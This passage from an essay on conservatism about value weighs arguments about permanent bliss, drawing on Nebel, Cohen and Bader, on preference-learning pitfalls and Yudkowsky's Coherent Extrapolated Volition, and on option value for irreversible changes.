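*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) uses this principle to answer the reversal test. An opponent of higher intelligence can say that a change in either direction would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present way of life. That gives them a reason to oppose both changes without claiming that the present level is best. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to wish his first children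 had lived, even though the new ones are just as valuable.

Nebel's principle protects things that are worth valuing for their own sake, such as friendships, works of art and traditions. He does not claim that the status quo deserves protection merely because it exists. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road with no accidents, costs or confusion. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because the British already drive there. The electricity survey looks similar, since people don't normally value power cuts for their own sake.

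The principle therefore gives no reason to preserve malaria. Nebel says that injustice and harm have negative value, and that preventing them usually matters more than keeping existing things of value. He also warns that people may use the principle to excuse a bias they already have.

Permanent bliss is a harder case because people might lose good things along with the bad. Someone who could never feel grief might love others differently. G. A. Cohen took a similar view of bad traits such as envy. He did not want genetic engineering to remove all of them, partly because they are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

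Pugh and colleagues reply with the example of a husband whose envy is destroying his marriage. If he takes a drug that reduces his envy, he gives up one existing trait to preserve something he values much more. They also point out that All Souls College in Oxford added plumbing and electricity and remained the same college, whereas a glass tower in its main courtyard would spoil it. Small increases in happiness might be like the plumbing if people kept their friendships and ambitions, while a sudden change to lifelong bliss might be more like the tower.

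Danaher (2016), in *An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement*, goes further and argues that we may need biomedical enhancement to maintain our present values. Conservatism about value is therefore compatible with a lot of biological change.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the reason to preserve things on the pain of severing our attachments to what makes up our lives. This seems a weaker objection to bliss than G. A. Cohen's, because people in permanent bliss would not suffer that pain afterwards. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. On that view, a new way of life starts with a disadvantage that shrinks as it acquires a history.

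### How much extra weight?

G. A. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement can justify replacing a valuable thing. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes the essay, expresses this as a condition. If $x$ is the value of the existing thing, $y$ the value of its replacement and $\Delta(x)$ the extra weight for already existing, then we should replace it only if

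$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

Suppose our present way of life is worth 60, and whatever already exists gets an extra weight of 10. Then a happier society worth 65 would not justify the change, but one worth 72 would.

Bader shows that this makes the right choice depend on the order of events. Suppose people should move from the society worth 60 to the one worth 72, but mistakenly move to the one worth 65. That society now exists and gets the extra weight, so the one worth 72 is no longer better by enough to justify another change, and they should stay where they are. The extra weight can therefore preserve the result of a recent mistake as well as a long-established way of life.

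Bader also asks whether existing bad things should get extra weight against them. If so, people could have reason to replace a bad situation with a slightly worse one, and then replace that with one that is worse still. If not, a defender of the principle has to explain why existence matters only for good things. Bader concludes that treating valuable things as having a status that people must respect is more promising than adding points to their value. That avoids these calculations, but it makes it harder to say when a very large benefit, such as the end of suffering, would justify a loss.

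### When a change alters the people who judge it

Even someone who gives the present no extra weight would struggle to infer from people's choices whether they want permanent bliss, because those choices involve temporary pleasures in lives that also contain pain. People take painkillers and go on holiday, but they also climb mountains and watch sad films. Many reward functions fit these choices equally well but assign very different values to a life without suffering.

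Asking people directly doesn't remove the problem. Those who haven't lived in bliss may refuse it because it is unfamiliar. Those who have would probably approve, but bliss might make them approve of almost anything. If people were 99% likely to say they were glad of the change whether it was good or bad for them, their saying so would be no evidence either way.

Nebel discusses a model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which preferences depend on a person's starting point. If $x$ is ordinary life and $y$ is bliss, the same person might have the preferences

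$$x \succ_x y \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \succ_y x$$

where the subscript shows which life they are living when they choose. There is no contradiction, because they never hold both preferences at once.

A reward learner that pooled such judgements would mostly measure how many people were living each way. Suppose everyone prefers their own kind of life, and 20% of people live in bliss. Ordinary life then wins 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of $\ln 4$, about 1.39 points. If the system moves another 60% of people into bliss, the learned reward reverses and gives bliss the same lead, even though nobody has discovered which life is better.

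Preferences that adapt to circumstances are sometimes suspect for other reasons. Nebel cites Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who comes to accept her position to cope with it. He adds that a preference can be good for someone to have without its object being good for them. A prisoner may be happier if they learn to like prison, but that does not make prison better for them than freedom.

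That doesn't mean we should ignore everyone whose preferences have changed. Children's preferences change enormously as they grow up, and Bostrom and Ord note that we don't think growing up is bad for them. A short, reversible trial of bliss would also help, because people could compare both lives from memory. But someone who has just returned might overrate bliss because they miss it, and a month of happiness would not show what 50 years of it does to a person or a society.

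### Extrapolating judgement instead of behaviour

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very capable AI should try to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, rather than extend a pattern in their behaviour. The AI would act where these predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

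In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A system that learned from Fred's behaviour might conclude that he likes box A, while one that extrapolated his judgement would correct his mistake and give him box B.

As a precaution, Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement before doing something new than before preventing something. If our better-informed selves would warn us against permanent bliss, the AI should listen to them quite readily. If they would recommend it for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI should demand much stronger evidence that it had predicted their advice correctly.

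Critics object that there may be no single answer to what people would want after such improvements. The same person might come to favour bliss if they first learned about the worst suffering in history, but reject it if they first spent years studying tragedy and grief. People's wishes might also grow further apart as they learned more. Yudkowsky himself soon considered the document outdated.

Nebel criticises a similar step in theories that judge a preference by whether it would survive ideal conditions. If those conditions remove a person's knowledge of which life is theirs, any preference for their present life will disappear. A philosopher who chooses such conditions assumes that the preference is irrational instead of showing it. An AI designer would likewise have to choose which attachments the improved people keep.

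Bliss also makes "knowing more" ambiguous. An improved person who has never felt bliss lacks the most relevant experience, but one who has felt it for years may have preferences that the bliss produced. Fred's case is easier because learning where the diamond is does not change whether he wants it.

### What waiting is worth

If people can't yet tell whether a permanent change is good, they may do better to wait even if its expected value is positive. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for the choice of whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Someone who develops it loses the chance to use what they learn afterwards. This chance has a value, which economists call option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

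Suppose a permanent change has a 90% chance of being 10 points a year better than the present and a 10% chance of being 50 points a year worse. People have 100 years in which to benefit from it, and they value every year equally.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $(0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50) \times 100$ | 400 |
| Wait five years, learn which case holds, and act only if it is good | $0.9 \times 10 \times 95$ | 855 |
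| Wait five years, learn nothing, and act anyway | $4 \times 95$ | 380 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

Waiting with learning is worth more than twice as much as acting now, because it avoids a century of harm in the bad case. Waiting without learning loses five years of a change with a positive expected value, and refusing the change permanently is the worst choice in the table.

A small chance of learning the answer is enough to justify waiting. If people have probability $\ell$ of learning it within five years, and otherwise act at the end of that time, waiting is worth $380 + 475\ell$. This is more than the 400 from acting now if $\ell$ is above about 4%. If they are certain to learn the answer eventually, it is worth waiting up to 55 years for it.

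How people learn matters as much as how long they wait. If scientists tested permanent bliss by asking volunteers whether they were glad of it, and the volunteers always said yes, the test would give the same result in the good and bad cases, so waiting for it would be worth only 380. A useful test would have to measure something that differs between the cases, such as whether people in bliss still look after their children or respond to danger.

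Such a test might require some people to change permanently. If 1% of the population changed now and their experience settled the question within five years, the total would be about 850, almost as much as if we could learn the answer without anyone changing. But these volunteers would bear all the harm in the bad case, and a test on 1% of people would miss harms that appear only when a whole society changes.

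If people could instead undo the change for everyone, adopting it at once would be better than waiting. They would find out within five years whether it was bad and could reverse it if so. Adopting it now is worth $0.9 \times 10 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 50 \times 5 = 875$, compared with 855 for waiting. The argument for delay therefore depends on the change being irreversible, and making bliss reversible would remove much of the reason to postpone it.

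Unlike the extra weight that G. A. Cohen gave to existing things, option value disappears once people know how the change would turn out. Suppose giving up our present way of life counts as an additional loss of 5 points a year. Acting now is then worth −100, while waiting to learn is still worth 427.5. If the additional loss is more than 10 points a year, people should refuse the change even when they are certain of the good case.
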